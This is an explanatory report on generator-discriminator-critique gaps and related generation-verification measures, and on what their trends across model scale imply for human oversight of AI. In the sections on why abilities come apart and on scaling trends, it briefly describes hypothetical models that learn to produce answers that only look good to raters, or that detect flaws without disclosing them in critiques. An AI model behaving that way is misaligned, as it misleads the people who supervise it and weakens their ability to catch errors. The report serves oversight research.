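# Generator, discriminator and critique gaps across model scale as evidence on whether AI oversight keeps pace

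## Writing an answer, judging it and explaining its flaws

A language model can write an answer, judge whether an answer is good, and explain what is wrong with it. Generator-discriminator-critique gaps are the differences in how well a model does these three things. A team at OpenAI defined and measured them in 2022 as part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks whose results are hard for them to check. The gaps matter for oversight because a person who relies on a model's explanations will miss flaws that the model detects but doesn't explain.

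Developers train models partly on human ratings. People score or compare answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. This works as long as raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives two examples of flaws that raters often miss, a bug somewhere in a codebase and a factual error in a long essay. A model trained by raters who miss these flaws may learn to write answers that look good but contain errors where raters don't check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that material may be hard to judge because it is too technical (machine code), because it is too complex (a company's whole network), or because its effects arrive too late (a new gene in an ecosystem).

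One remedy is to give the rater an assistant. Someone rating a novel could have one model summarise the plot and another check the grammar, both smaller jobs than writing the novel. A critique is a particularly direct form of help, in which a model names a flaw in the answer and the person checks whether it is real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the three-way comparison, states the underlying assumption that judging the help is easier than judging the original answer. For instance, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it.

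### The "Minecraft Steve" summary

An example from Saunders and colleagues illustrates the three abilities with one text. A narrator describes a quiet king who gives no orders, does whatever needs doing himself and takes the narrator adventuring. The narrator ends by thanking "king Steve", and the last words of the text are "Minecraft Steve". The task is to summarise the story's setting.

The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, calls the king good and active, and describes the narrator as a child who has always wondered why he is so different. A model that writes such an answer is acting as a generator.

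The next task is to say whether the summary contains any flaws, and here the verdict is "Yes". A model that gives such a verdict or score is a discriminator. Since about 2023 most researchers have called it a verifier, and it may reason in text before giving its verdict.

Then comes the critique: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The model that writes it is the critic.

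A rater who sees only the "Yes" has a reason to distrust the summary but still has to search the story for the problem. A rater who sees the critique can look for signs of a video game, find the word "Minecraft" and accept the point. If the story had contained nothing of the sort, the rater could have thrown the critique out just as quickly. (In the paper's example the critique passes, and a revised summary sets the kingdom in Minecraft.)

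Saunders and colleagues trained each of their models on all of these tasks together, so that the critic could use whatever the answer-writer had learned about the text. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) used prompting alone to have GPT-4 guess answers, judge them with a yes or no, and write critiques.

### The three gaps and their signs

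A summary, a yes-or-no judgment and a written criticism can't be compared directly, so Saunders and colleagues measure all three abilities by the quality of answers. They use best-of-N sampling, in which the generator writes N answers to the same question and a selection procedure keeps one.

G is the average quality of a single answer, with no selection. D is the average quality of the answer that the discriminator ranks highest. C is the average quality of the answer selected using critiques. The critic writes a critique of each answer, a person (or a program standing in for one) judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer that looks best after these judgments is selected. Suppose the generator wrote two summaries of the Minecraft story and only one mentioned the game. A good discriminator would choose that one, and so would a person reading good critiques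 of both.

Two letters name each gap, and its value is the performance of the second letter minus that of the first.

| Gap | Calculation | Above zero | Below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | D − G | The discriminator picks better answers than chance would | Its picks are worse than a random answer |
| GC | C − G | Critiques, once checked, pick better answers than chance would | Selecting by critiques makes the answers worse |
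| CD | D − C | The discriminator's verdicts pick better answers than the critiques do | The critiques pick better answers than the verdicts do |

Since D − G = (C − G) + (D − C), the GD gap is the sum of the GC and CD gaps, and any two of the gaps determine the third. If, for example, G is 4.0, C is 4.3 and D is 4.5 on a rating scale from 1 to 7, the model's own judgement can raise the quality of its answers by 0.5 points. Critiques that a person can check account for 0.3 of that, and the remaining 0.2 is the CD gap. The sum holds only if all three figures come from the same questions and generator, with the same N and the same measure of quality. A GD gap in percentage points of accuracy cannot be combined with a GC gap in rating points.

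The names for these gaps vary. The 2022 paper credits Alex Gray with coining "generator-discriminator gap". The essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* writes "discriminator-critique (DC) gap" for what the paper calls the CD gap, but under either name a large gap means that the model judges answers better than it critiques them. The essay treats this gap as a measure of latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but doesn't tell people. Much of the later literature compares only writing and judging, under the name "generation-verification gap".

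### Why the abilities might come apart

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, while a finished grid is trivial to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that anyone with a verifier also has a generator, because they can propose candidates and test each one until something passes. The difference between the two is the computation the search takes. Best-of-N is a small search of this kind, so it can turn a GD gap into better answers.

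The size of the gap depends on the problem. A hash function turns any file into a short string and is very hard to run backwards. Computing a file's hash may leave no gap, since the obvious way to check a claimed hash is to compute it again. Running the function backwards may leave an enormous gap, because testing a proposed file takes a single run of the function, but finding a file that fits could take an astronomical number of tries. Some tasks are harder to judge than to do. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* observes that it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog and very difficult to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

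Factual recall, as well as search, may also cause a gap between writing an answer and judging it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates computational gaps from factual ones. To answer "What is the capital of France?", a model has to recall the right name and produce it out of its whole vocabulary, while "Is Paris the capital of France?" only requires it to recognize the answer and choose between two labels.

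The CD gap concerns a different pair of abilities, recognising and explaining. Most people can tell a cat from a dog but would struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. A discriminator can likewise rely on cues that no critique would mention. Saunders and colleagues suggest that theirs might identify a summary's author by writing style and guess that this author tends to leave things out. It could then give the Minecraft summary a correct "Yes" without detecting that the video game was missing. The discriminator's advantage in a positive CD gap may therefore come from statistical hunches rather than specific flaws that the model could have reported.

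Saunders and colleagues give reasons why C can exceed D, even though a model that can explain a flaw has presumably detected it. Their C includes a person who checks each critique, so the critic can raise an objection it has little confidence in and let the person decide whether it is valid, while the discriminator gets no such help. Writing the objection down may also improve the judgement, as working through a problem in text often does. C could also exceed D where human labels are poor. If no programmer yet knows of some common security vulnerability, labels marking code as safe or unsafe will not train a discriminator to detect it, but a critic might still describe the vulnerability in terms that a programmer could confirm.

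Even the expected sign of the GC gap is unclear. Pointing out what is wrong with a poor story plot is easier than writing a good story, so C should exceed G there. But someone may know how to smile for a photograph and be unable to explain why another person's smile looks false, in which case G exceeds C.

### The analogy with complexity theory

To argue that judging is easier than writing, researchers often use an analogy from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses the example of a round trip through a network that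 visits every point exactly once. Known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case to find such a route, but checking a proposed one is quick. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, although nobody has proved it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, applied this to human supervision. Tasks that people can do themselves correspond to P, and tasks whose results they can judge correspond to NP. In the second case the model has to find an answer x to a question q such that H(q, x) = 1, where H is the human judge and 1 means acceptance. When people can't judge an answer unaided, a critic comes in, and the condition becomes

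∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is an answer x that the judge accepts no matter which critique y the critic offers. The medieval-kingdom summary fails this test because one valid critique is enough for the judge to reject it. The formula belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with P and NP. Critiques of critiques lead to the third level, and each further round of critique adds another.

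The analogy explains why critiques are a natural kind of help, but it is weak evidence about any actual model. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". Complexity classes describe worst cases. If P and NP differ, no fast algorithm solves every instance of the round-trip problem, but that doesn't tell us how hard an ordinary summary is to write or check. The analogy also assumes a judge H that never makes a mistake and, with the words "whatever critique", a critic that will find any flaw that exists. The gaps are meant partly to measure how far a trained critic falls short of that.

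In 2024, Stechly and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a task's complexity should be largely irrelevant to a language model's performance if the model is doing something closer to approximate retrieval from its training text. If so, a model could be better at writing answers than at judging them simply because its training text contained many solutions and few checks of them.

Not every task resembles a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Similarly, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* concedes that if code comes from an untrustworthy author and reviewers dare not run it, they might find it easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. A critique can also be no easier to check than the proposal it criticizes.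 For example, a proposal for solving climate change raises economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate.

### Ground truth, error rates and model scale

Any measurement of these gaps needs a ground truth, a standard that settles whether an answer is right and whether a critique is valid. It may be an answer key, a program (often called an oracle) or human judgement. Stechly and colleagues chose formal puzzles because a program can check them. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, a few lines of code can check both a proposed expression and what a model says about it. No such program exists for summaries, so people have to supply the standard. But the research is motivated by the flaws people overlook, and a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a sound critique of a bad one. Saunders and colleagues discuss a workaround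 in which more knowledgeable people provide the ground truth and people with less knowledge or time act as the raters who need help.

Many studies of verifiers report error rates instead of best-of-N scores. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of flawed answers that it rejects. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of verifiers on mathematics, applies both rates to individual steps of a solution, and *Variation in Verification* (2025) also treats recognising correct solutions and detecting errors separately. "Positive" here means the answer is correct, so the "Yes" in the Minecraft example, which reports a flaw, counts as a rejection.

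A useless verifier can still score high on plain accuracy. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate, with a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 50%, the same as random guessing. The true negative rate also depends on which wrong answers the verifier sees. Davidson and colleagues point out that a verifier asked about the capital of France will reject "Banana" far more readily than "London".

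A verifier can do well at best-of-N selection and still have a high error rate. Best-of-N depends only on how the verifier ranks answers to the same question, so a verifier that scores every answer too high can still pick the best one. But if a person relies on its verdicts on individual answers, the inflated scores let flawed answers through.

"Model scale" can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the computation spent on pretraining (the first and longest phase of training), or the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Davidson and colleagues measure scale by parameter count and compare, for example, the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. Saunders and colleagues had five pretrained models that differed in their training data, among other things, which made parameter count a poor measure. They instead used the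 loss on held-out human-written examples after fine-tuning, treating a lower loss as a larger scale. Test-time compute, the computation a model spends on longer reasoning or extra samples when someone uses it, can change how well a model writes or judges without changing its scale.

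## How the gaps are calculated

Saunders and colleagues calculate their gaps from the model's choices between its own answers, and people or a program check how good the chosen answers are. Later studies use simpler calculations under similar names, and one of the resulting measures increases when the verifier gets worse.

### Choosing between two answers

The main results use N = 2. The generator writes two answers to the same question, with some randomness in its word choice so that they can differ.

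To measure D, the discriminator reads each answer and considers whether it contains a flaw. The researchers don't use its literal "Yes" or "No". They take the probabilities that the model gives to these two words and calculate a score:

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A score near 1 means that the model expects a flaw, so the discriminator's pick is the answer with the lower score.

To measure C, the model writes one critique of each answer. The prompt already contains the "Yes", so the model has to criticize even a perfect answer. A human labeler then decides whether each critique is valid and, if so, how severe the flaw is. The grades were minor, medium, major and critical, each meant to be about twice as bad as the one before. An invalid critique counts as the least severe. The pick is the answer with the less severe critique.

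In the earlier Minecraft example, only the second summary mentions the game. If the discriminator scores the two summaries 0.8 and 0.3, it picks the second, which has the lower score. The critic writes that the first summary should mention the video game, and a person accepts this as a major flaw. It writes that the second should describe the king's castle, but the person finds no castle in the story and rejects the critique. C therefore picks the second summary too. If both critiques had asked for the imaginary castle, the person would have rejected both and had no reason to prefer either summary, while D would still have picked the right one. The CD gap is positive when this happens on enough questions.

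The last step is to compare each pick with an answer sampled without any selection. Saunders and colleagues have labelers rate answers from 1 to 7 or choose the better of two answers shown side by side, or they count the share of answers in which labelers find no flaw. On the formal tasks, a program marks each answer right or wrong. The human measures come with what Saunders and colleagues call a large caveat. If labelers systematically overlook some kind of flaw, a pick gets no credit for avoiding it.

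### Win rates and their ceiling

The win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which the pick beats a plain sample from the same generator, with a tie counting as half a win. G is always 50% on this measure, because two plain samples are equally likely to beat each other. This shared baseline makes models of different sizes easier to compare, but the win rate doesn't measure how much better the pick is.

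Even a perfect selector can't reach 100%. Suppose the plain sample is one of the N answers, taken at random. It is the pick itself 1/N of the time, which counts as half a win. The rest of the time a perfect selector wins. Its win rate is therefore

(1/N) × ½ + (1 − 1/N) × 1 = 1 − 1/(2N)

A perfect selector would win 75% of comparisons for N = 2 and about 94% for N = 8. With two answers, neither the GD gap nor the GC gap can therefore exceed 25 percentage points, and a gap of 10 points is two fifths of the maximum. In practice the ceiling is a little lower because labelers call some pairs equal. If the plain sample were a fresh third answer rather than one of the two, it would be the best of the three one time in three, and a perfect selector would win only 67% of comparisons.

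When answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate follows from accuracy. Many comparisons are then ties, because both answers are right or both are wrong. Wins minus losses equals the accuracy after selection minus the generator's accuracy, since ties add the same amount to both accuracies. Counting each tie as half a win gives

win rate = (1 + accuracy after selection − generator accuracy) / 2

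If a generator is right 60% of the time and selection raises this to 70%, the win rate is 55%, so a 10-point gap in accuracy becomes a 5-point gap in win rate.

Right-or-wrong tasks also lower the highest possible win rate. A perfect selector fails only if both answers are wrong, which happens 16% of the time with this generator, so the selector's accuracy would be 84% and its win rate 62%. With two answers, the win rate on a right-or-wrong task can't exceed 62.5%, and it reaches that only if the generator is right exactly half the time. A 55% win rate on addition is therefore closer to the maximum than 55% on summaries. Saunders and colleagues plot a perfect selector's result alongside the formal-task gaps, so readers can see how large the gaps could have been.

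### Why best-of-N instead of plain accuracy

The gap calculation uses best-of-N instead of the share of the discriminator's verdicts that are correct, which is simpler to count but depends on the mix of answers the discriminator sees. All the discriminators learned from the same dataset, but the generators differed considerably in how often their answers had flaws. A discriminator that has learned to expect flaws in 85% of answers may say "Yes" too often about a generator whose answers have flaws only 65% of the time. Its accuracy would then fall even if it ranked every answer correctly. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so the discriminator doesn't need to be recalibrated for each generator.

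Plain accuracy also mixes up two skills, judging answers and recognising hard questions. If half the questions on a test are so hard that the model nearly always fails them, a discriminator that can recognise those questions could score well by rejecting every answer to them and accepting the rest, without reading any of the answers. Best-of-N removes this shortcut because both candidates answer the same question.

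Developers who want to train a generator to produce answers that a discriminator approves of can also use this method to test that training signal first. A positive GD gap shows, before any training, that selecting by the discriminator's score improves the answers. The GC gap does the same for a person who checks critiques. Increasing N makes the test harder, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a bad answer that scores well. Saunders and colleagues also ran the test with larger N. The method works with any model that can rank answers, including a reward model trained on human preferences.

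### The person inside C

Checking the critiques gives C an advantage over D. For addition, one of the formal tasks, a critique names a wrong digit and gives the correct value. The checking program rejects every such critique of a correct sum, so a false objection can't make a correct answer lose to a wrong one. At worst, the critic misses the error in the wrong sum and the choice between the two answers is random. Apart from chance, then, C can't fall below G on the formal tasks, whereas D can, because a discriminator may prefer the wrong sum.

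Saunders and colleagues describe this as letting the critic search a little against the ground truth. They suspect that it explains the negative CD gaps on some of their formal tasks, though they didn't test this. They expect the effect to shrink with scale, because judging a critique is much easier than finding one and a large model should learn to predict the person's judgement. They also consider it a real benefit of involving a person. Including that benefit is fair when predicting how well assisted raters will do, but it distorts an estimate of how much of what the model can detect ends up in its critiques. For that purpose, a negative CD gap doesn't show that the model has explained everything it noticed.

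Four variants of C differ in how many critiques the model writes and how much the person does. Three of them (C_m, C_8 and C_m8) use a helpfulness score, the model's own estimate of the probability that a critique is valid and helpful.

| Measure | Critiques of each answer | What determines how bad the answer looks |
|---|---|---|
| C | One | A person judges the critique's validity and severity |
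| C_m | One | The model's helpfulness score replaces the person |
| C_8 | Eight, of which the helpfulness score selects one | A person judges the selected critique |
| C_h8 | Eight | A person reads all eight, and the most severe valid one counts |
| C_m8 | Eight, of which the helpfulness score selects one | The score of the selected critique replaces the person |

C_m is the fairest match for D, since the model has to both produce the objection and identify it as a good one. C_h8 is closest to real assistance, in which a rater looks through a list of possible flaws. But it gives the critic seven extra attempts, so a CD gap that uses C_h8 compares a single verdict with eight critiques, which take more computation. On summaries, people judging eight critiques chose better answers than people judging one preselected critique, but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

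The variants without a person have a weakness of their own, because a critique can be helpful even when the flaw it identifies is minor. Among the paper's samples, the model gives a helpfulness score of 0.73 to a critique that corrects "principals" to "principles". It gives 0.78 to a critique pointing out that an answer about the coronavirus attributes a use to a Navy ship that the article never mentions. Labelers accepted both critiques. Under C_m, the spelling mistake would count as nearly as bad as the invented fact. Saunders and colleagues say that a model trained to predict severity would be better, but they had not trained one.

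The researchers also ran a test in which labelers wrote an honest answer to a question and then a deliberately misleading one. The writer knows which answer contains the planted flaw, and this provides the ground truth, so the test doesn't depend on raters noticing flaws. The researchers counted how often the model preferred the honest answer, comparing its direct verdicts with the helpfulness score of its best critique.

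### The gain from filtering answers

The most common later measure drops critiques altogether. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, study self-improvement, in which a model judges its own answers and then trains on the ones it approves of. They define the generation-verification gap as

GV gap = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is the generator. Given a question x, it produces each possible answer y with some probability.
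- u(x, y) is the true quality of an answer. On the mathematics tests it is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
- J(f) is the average of u over the questions and the generator's answers, so on these tests it is the generator's accuracy.
- û is the verifier's estimate of u. The verifier, which the paper calls g, may be the same model as f or a different one.
- w turns the verifier's score into a weight of zero or more.
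- f[w(û)] is the generator after reweighting. The probability of each answer is multiplied by its weight, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to 1.

In most of the experiments, w is a filter that gives an answer a weight of 1 if its score reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The GV gap is then the accuracy of the answers that pass minus the accuracy of all answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 45 right and 20 wrong ones pass, so accuracy rises from 50% to 69%, a GV gap of 19 points. The paper also includes a smoother weight, exp(û/β), which corresponds to reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A smaller β gives high-scoring answers more weight relative to the others.

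For any one question, the gain has a simple form:

gain = Cov(u, w) / average weight

Cov(u, w) is the covariance of true quality and weight, which is positive when better answers tend to get larger weights. A verifier that gives every answer the same weight makes this covariance zero, so it produces no gain, however many of its verdicts are correct.

This is close to D − G, but a filter can keep many answers where best-of-N keeps one. A fixed threshold also makes calibration matter again. A verifier that gives every answer 9 or 10 out of 10 may rank them well, yet a threshold of 8 would remove nothing. This matters in practice because Song and colleagues found that 10 was the most common score for all their models. They also tried thresholds that keep a set share of the highest-scoring answers. They report results at the thresholds that worked best, which probably makes the gaps look somewhat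 larger than a threshold chosen in advance would.

An absolute gain says little about a generator that is already good. If it is right 99% of the time, the GV gap can't exceed one point, and the remaining errors are probably hard to spot. The relative gap therefore divides the gain by the room for improvement:

relative gap = average over questions of (quality after filtering − quality before) / (best possible quality − quality before)

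In the example above, where accuracy went from 50% to 69%, the relative gap on a single question would be 38%.

The formula calculates a relative gap for each question and then averages the gaps, and this order affects the result. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 100% on one question and leaves it at 10% on another. The relative gaps are 100% and 0%, which average to 50%. Dividing the average gain of 5 points by the average room for improvement of 50 points would give only 10%. The relative gap therefore gives a lot of weight to small gains and losses on questions that the model nearly always gets right. It is undefined for a question that the model never gets wrong.

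For each question, Song and colleagues sample 128 answers and verify each answer once. They use models that have had no training after pretraining, to keep the effects of later training out of the comparison. Their verifiers score answers in three ways:

- **Multiple choice.** The model labels the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is the probability of "Correct" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. Apart from its direction, this is the same calculation as the 2022 discriminator's score.
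- **Written reasoning.** The model explains its assessment and then gives a score, either from 1 to 10 or simply 0 or 1.
- **Tournament.** The model compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance to the next round. Playing on until one answer is left amounts to best-of-N. No answer gets a score of its own, so this method doesn't fit the formula directly, and the researchers measure the accuracy of the answers that survive each round.

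A verifier may well describe a flaw in its written reasoning, but only its final score affects the result. Nobody checks whether the flaw exists, so a verifier that reaches the right score for a false reason gets full credit. The GV gap with written reasoning is therefore a version of the GD gap, even though the model has produced something that looks like a critique.

The gap is also measured before any retraining. Earlier studies often measured self-improvement by a model's accuracy after it had trained on answers it had approved. Song and colleagues found that part of the gain in accuracy came from models learning the answer format the test required, which has nothing to do with judging answers.

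### The same name for the verifier's shortfall

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the name for a different quantity:

Pass@K − success rate

Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct. The success rate is the share of questions for which the verification method selects a correct answer. The gap between the two is zero for a perfect verifier, and a large gap means that the verifier often failed to select correct answers the model had written. A smaller gap is therefore better here, whereas a larger GV gap as Song and colleagues define it means that verification helped more.

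For right-or-wrong questions with K = N, the two ideas fit together:

(success rate − generator accuracy) + (Pass@K − success rate) = Pass@K − generator accuracy

The first bracket on the left is the GD gap, and the second is the shortfall. For the generator that was right 60% of the time, selecting between two answers gave 70% and perfect selection would have given 84%, so the GD gap is 10 points and the shortfall is 14. A better verifier moves points from the shortfall to the GD gap. Researchers can therefore describe the same improvement as a "shrinking generation-verification gap" or a growing one, depending on which of the two quantities they call the gap.

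### Differences in accuracy on facts

Davidson and colleagues don't select among answers at all. They ask a model for a fact and separately ask it to judge a proposed answer, then compare the two accuracies. U_G is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. Verification accuracy is

U_V = (1 − α) × P(accepts the correct answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer)

where α is the probability that a user proposes a wrong answer. The experiments set α to 0.5, which makes U_V the balanced accuracy. The GV gap in this sense is U_V − U_G.

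The researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves. For basketball results, they changed the final score by 1 to 10 points, and for lottery draws, they changed two of the five winning numbers. In the experiments that taught models made-up facts, they asked the model both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to offset its tendency to agree with what the question suggests.

Because a verifier can get a respectable U_V by always giving the likelier verdict, Davidson and colleagues also define a corrected value:

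U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

A useful verifier has to score above 0.9 at α = 0.1 and above 0.5 at α = 0.5. Without the correction, a model that can't recall any facts and guesses every verdict would show a gap of 0.5. The results include a similar case, in which the smallest GPT-5.4 model has the largest uncorrected gap in its family although its verdicts are less accurate than guessing.

However, the correction puts U_V′ and U_G on different scales. At α = 0.5, U_V′ can't exceed 0.5, while U_G can reach 1, so a model that recalls and judges every fact perfectly would have a corrected gap of −0.5. U_V′ shows whether the verifier is useful, but subtracting U_G from it doesn't show which ability is stronger.

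The signs in the comparison of model sizes are also inconsistent. The caption defines the gap as U_G − U_V (generation minus verification), the reverse of the order used in this report, but the printed gaps are positive and match U_V − U_G without the correction. For the largest GPT-5.4 model, for example, U_V is 0.73, U_G is 0.45 and the gap appears as 0.28. The column for changes in the gap is also unreliable, since it gives −0.05 for a step where the gap grows from 0.28 to 0.33.

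A second version of the measure applies to a model that judges its own answers. It replaces α with the model's error rate, 1 − U_G, and subtracts U_G from the resulting verification accuracy, U_SV. A verifier that accepts every answer then has a gap of zero, as it should. But a verifier that rejects every answer is right whenever the generator is wrong. If the generator is right 20% of the time, this verifier is 80% accurate and has a gap of 60 points, even though it can't help anyone find a correct answer.

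Only the 2022 definition includes critiques. The other measures can show whether a model judges answers well, but not whether it could give a person a reason to check.

| Definition | Calculation | Ground truth | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD, GC and CD gaps (Saunders and colleagues) | D − G, C − G and D − C, using best-of-N | Human judgement for summaries, a program for formal tasks | How often a verdict on a single answer is wrong |
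| GV gap (Song and colleagues) | J(f[w(û)]) − J(f) | Answer keys | Critiques, and how much room for improvement there was |
| Relative gap (Song and colleagues) | Gain divided by room for improvement, averaged over questions | Answer keys | Critiques, and the size of the gain in accuracy |
| Verifier's shortfall (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*) | Pass@K − success rate | Whether each sampled answer is correct | Critiques, and how much selection improved on a single answer |
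| Factual gap (Davidson and colleagues) | U_V − U_G, with U_V′ as a check against guessing | Recorded or invented facts | Critiques, and whether the verdicts would improve the model's own answers |
| Factual gap for self-verification (Davidson and colleagues) | U_SV − U_G | Recorded or invented facts | Critiques, and any correction for a verifier that always rejects |

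## Which trends would mean that oversight keeps pace

Larger language models tend to judge answers and explain flaws better than smaller ones, but they also write better answers, and the mistakes that remain tend to be subtler. Saunders and colleagues describe these as competing trends. A gap measured on a model's own answers reflects both. It tends to rise if the model's judgement improves faster than its mistakes become harder to find, and to fall in the opposite case. It can also fall because a model that writes better answers leaves fewer mistakes to remove.

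"Keeping pace" can mean two things. One is that the answers people accept after checking get better as models grow. The other is that people, with a model's help, keep catching at least the same share of the flaws. A larger model can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

### Rising, flat and falling gaps

Suppose a small model has the scores from the earlier example, with G at 4.0, C at 4.3 and D at 4.5 on a rating scale from 1 to 7. Its GD gap is 0.5, its GC gap 0.3 and its CD gap 0.2. A larger model has a G of 4.6. The table shows four possibilities for its other scores (all the figures are invented).

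| What happens in the larger model | G | C | D | GD gap | GC gap | CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores improve equally | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Critiques catch up with verdicts | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verdicts improve faster than critiques | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Neither verdicts nor critiques help | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

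A rising GD gap means the discriminator's verdicts improve the answers more than they did at a smaller scale, which gives developers a stronger signal to train on. A flat gap is also fairly good news if G is rising, because the discriminator is adding the same amount to better answers. The small model's 0.5-point gap was a sixth of the distance from its G score to a perfect 7, and the larger model's 0.5-point gap is about a fifth.

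A falling GD gap is harder to interpret. The generator may have learned to avoid the errors that the discriminator detects, for instance by training on answers that the discriminator selected. Song and colleagues found that a few rounds of such training removed almost the whole gap. Alternatively, the discriminator may no longer be able to detect the errors. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time on its own and 70% when the discriminator selects among its answers. If further training brings both figures to 70%, the generator has probably learned to avoid those errors. If a larger model gets 62% on both, the generator has barely improved and the discriminator has stopped helping.

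These outcomes differ greatly in average quality, but they are much the same for a person who wants to catch the remaining errors, because in both cases the discriminator does no better than chance at choosing between right and wrong answers to a question. It also helps to test the new discriminator on a fixed set of older answers. If it catches the old errors at least as well as its predecessor did, the new errors must be harder to detect.

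A rising GC gap means a person who checks critiques can improve the answers more than before. This assumes people stay reliable as the critiques become more sophisticated. If they start to accept convincing but false objections, C will fall even if the critic finds as many real flaws as before.

Saunders and colleagues explain the danger of a negative GC gap with a thought experiment that they call highly speculative. They imagine a task that people can judge only with the help of critiques. The model can write a good answer, but it can't always explain why a worse one is worse. When it can't, raters have no reason to mark the worse answer down, so training doesn't discourage it. As training continues, the generator learns to write answers against which the critic can't raise an objection that raters accept. Such answers look good to people but may not be good. The proposed remedy is to train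 the critic until C is at least as high as G.

The thought experiment uses "negative gap" more loosely than the best-of-N calculation, in which even a critic that never writes anything useful has a gap of zero. The calculated gap could turn negative after so much training against the critic that the answers with the fewest accepted objections are the worst ones. A GC gap that shrinks towards zero while many answers are still flawed is therefore already a warning.

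Saunders and colleagues consider closing the CD gap a more ambitious goal than making the GC gap positive. Ideally, a model with no CD gap could explain to a person every flaw it detects. People could then notice misleading answers fairly easily, even though the model wouldn't have to explain everything it knows.

However, the CD gap in the table is zero both where critiques catch up with verdicts and where neither helps. Interpreting the CD gap therefore requires a second gap, and a fall in the CD gap is good news only if C has risen towards D.

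Equal averages can also hide differences between individual answers. Suppose that, out of 100 flawed answers, the discriminator rejects 40 and the critic exposes the flaws in 40, but only 10 answers are in both groups. The two methods might well produce similar average quality and a CD gap near zero, even though the model rejected 30 flawed answers without explaining what is wrong with them. Researchers would have to compare verdicts and critiques answer by answer to find these cases.

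A rising CD gap means that the model's critiques leave out more of what it detects. The GD gap can rise at the same time, as in the table's third case, where it grows from 0.5 to 0.8 while the GC gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. Someone looking only at the GD gap would conclude that oversight was improving. A flat, positive CD gap is less alarming, but it means that scale alone isn't bringing the model's critiques closer to its verdicts.

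Saunders and colleagues give reasons for caution about training on a model's verdicts, even when these are better than its critiques. A discriminator trained on labels that miss certain flaws may come to prefer misleading answers, and selecting by its score would then produce a misleading generator. They also expect that where real outcomes are slow or expensive to observe, developers will be tempted to train on substitutes, with little insight into how the resulting systems will behave in new situations.

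### Two models that support opposite conclusions

Even the GD gap can give conflicting evidence about whether oversight keeps pace. In a hypothetical example, two models judge their own answers, and a filter removes every answer the model rejects. Model B is right far more often than Model A but detects a smaller share of its own errors. All questions are equally hard, so the relative gap is the gain in accuracy from filtering divided by the room for improvement.

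| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 60% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| True negative rate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 100 answers | 60 × 0.90 = 54 | 90 × 0.95 = 85.5 |
| Flawed answers accepted, out of 100 answers | 40 × 0.50 = 20 | 10 × 0.60 = 6 |
| Accuracy after filtering | 54 / 74 = 73.0% | 85.5 / 91.5 = 93.4% |
| Gain from filtering | 13.0 points | 3.4 points |
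| Relative gap | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all answers | 20% | 6% |
| Share of errors missed | 50% | 60% |

The relative gap has risen slightly, and undetected errors have fallen from 20% of all answers to 6%, which could support the argument that oversight keeps pace. But one could also argue that oversight is stalling, because filtering adds only about a quarter as much accuracy as before and the verifier now misses 60% of errors instead of 50%.

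They disagree partly because neither version of the gap isolates the verifier's skill. With the filter used here, the gain in accuracy is

gain = p(1 − p)(a − b) / s

where p is the generator's accuracy, a is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, b is the share of flawed answers that it accepts, and s is the share of all answers that it accepts. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the generator is right half the time and shrinks towards zero as it approaches perfection. It is 0.24 for Model A and 0.09 for Model B, so the gain would fall steeply even if the verifier stayed exactly as good as it was.

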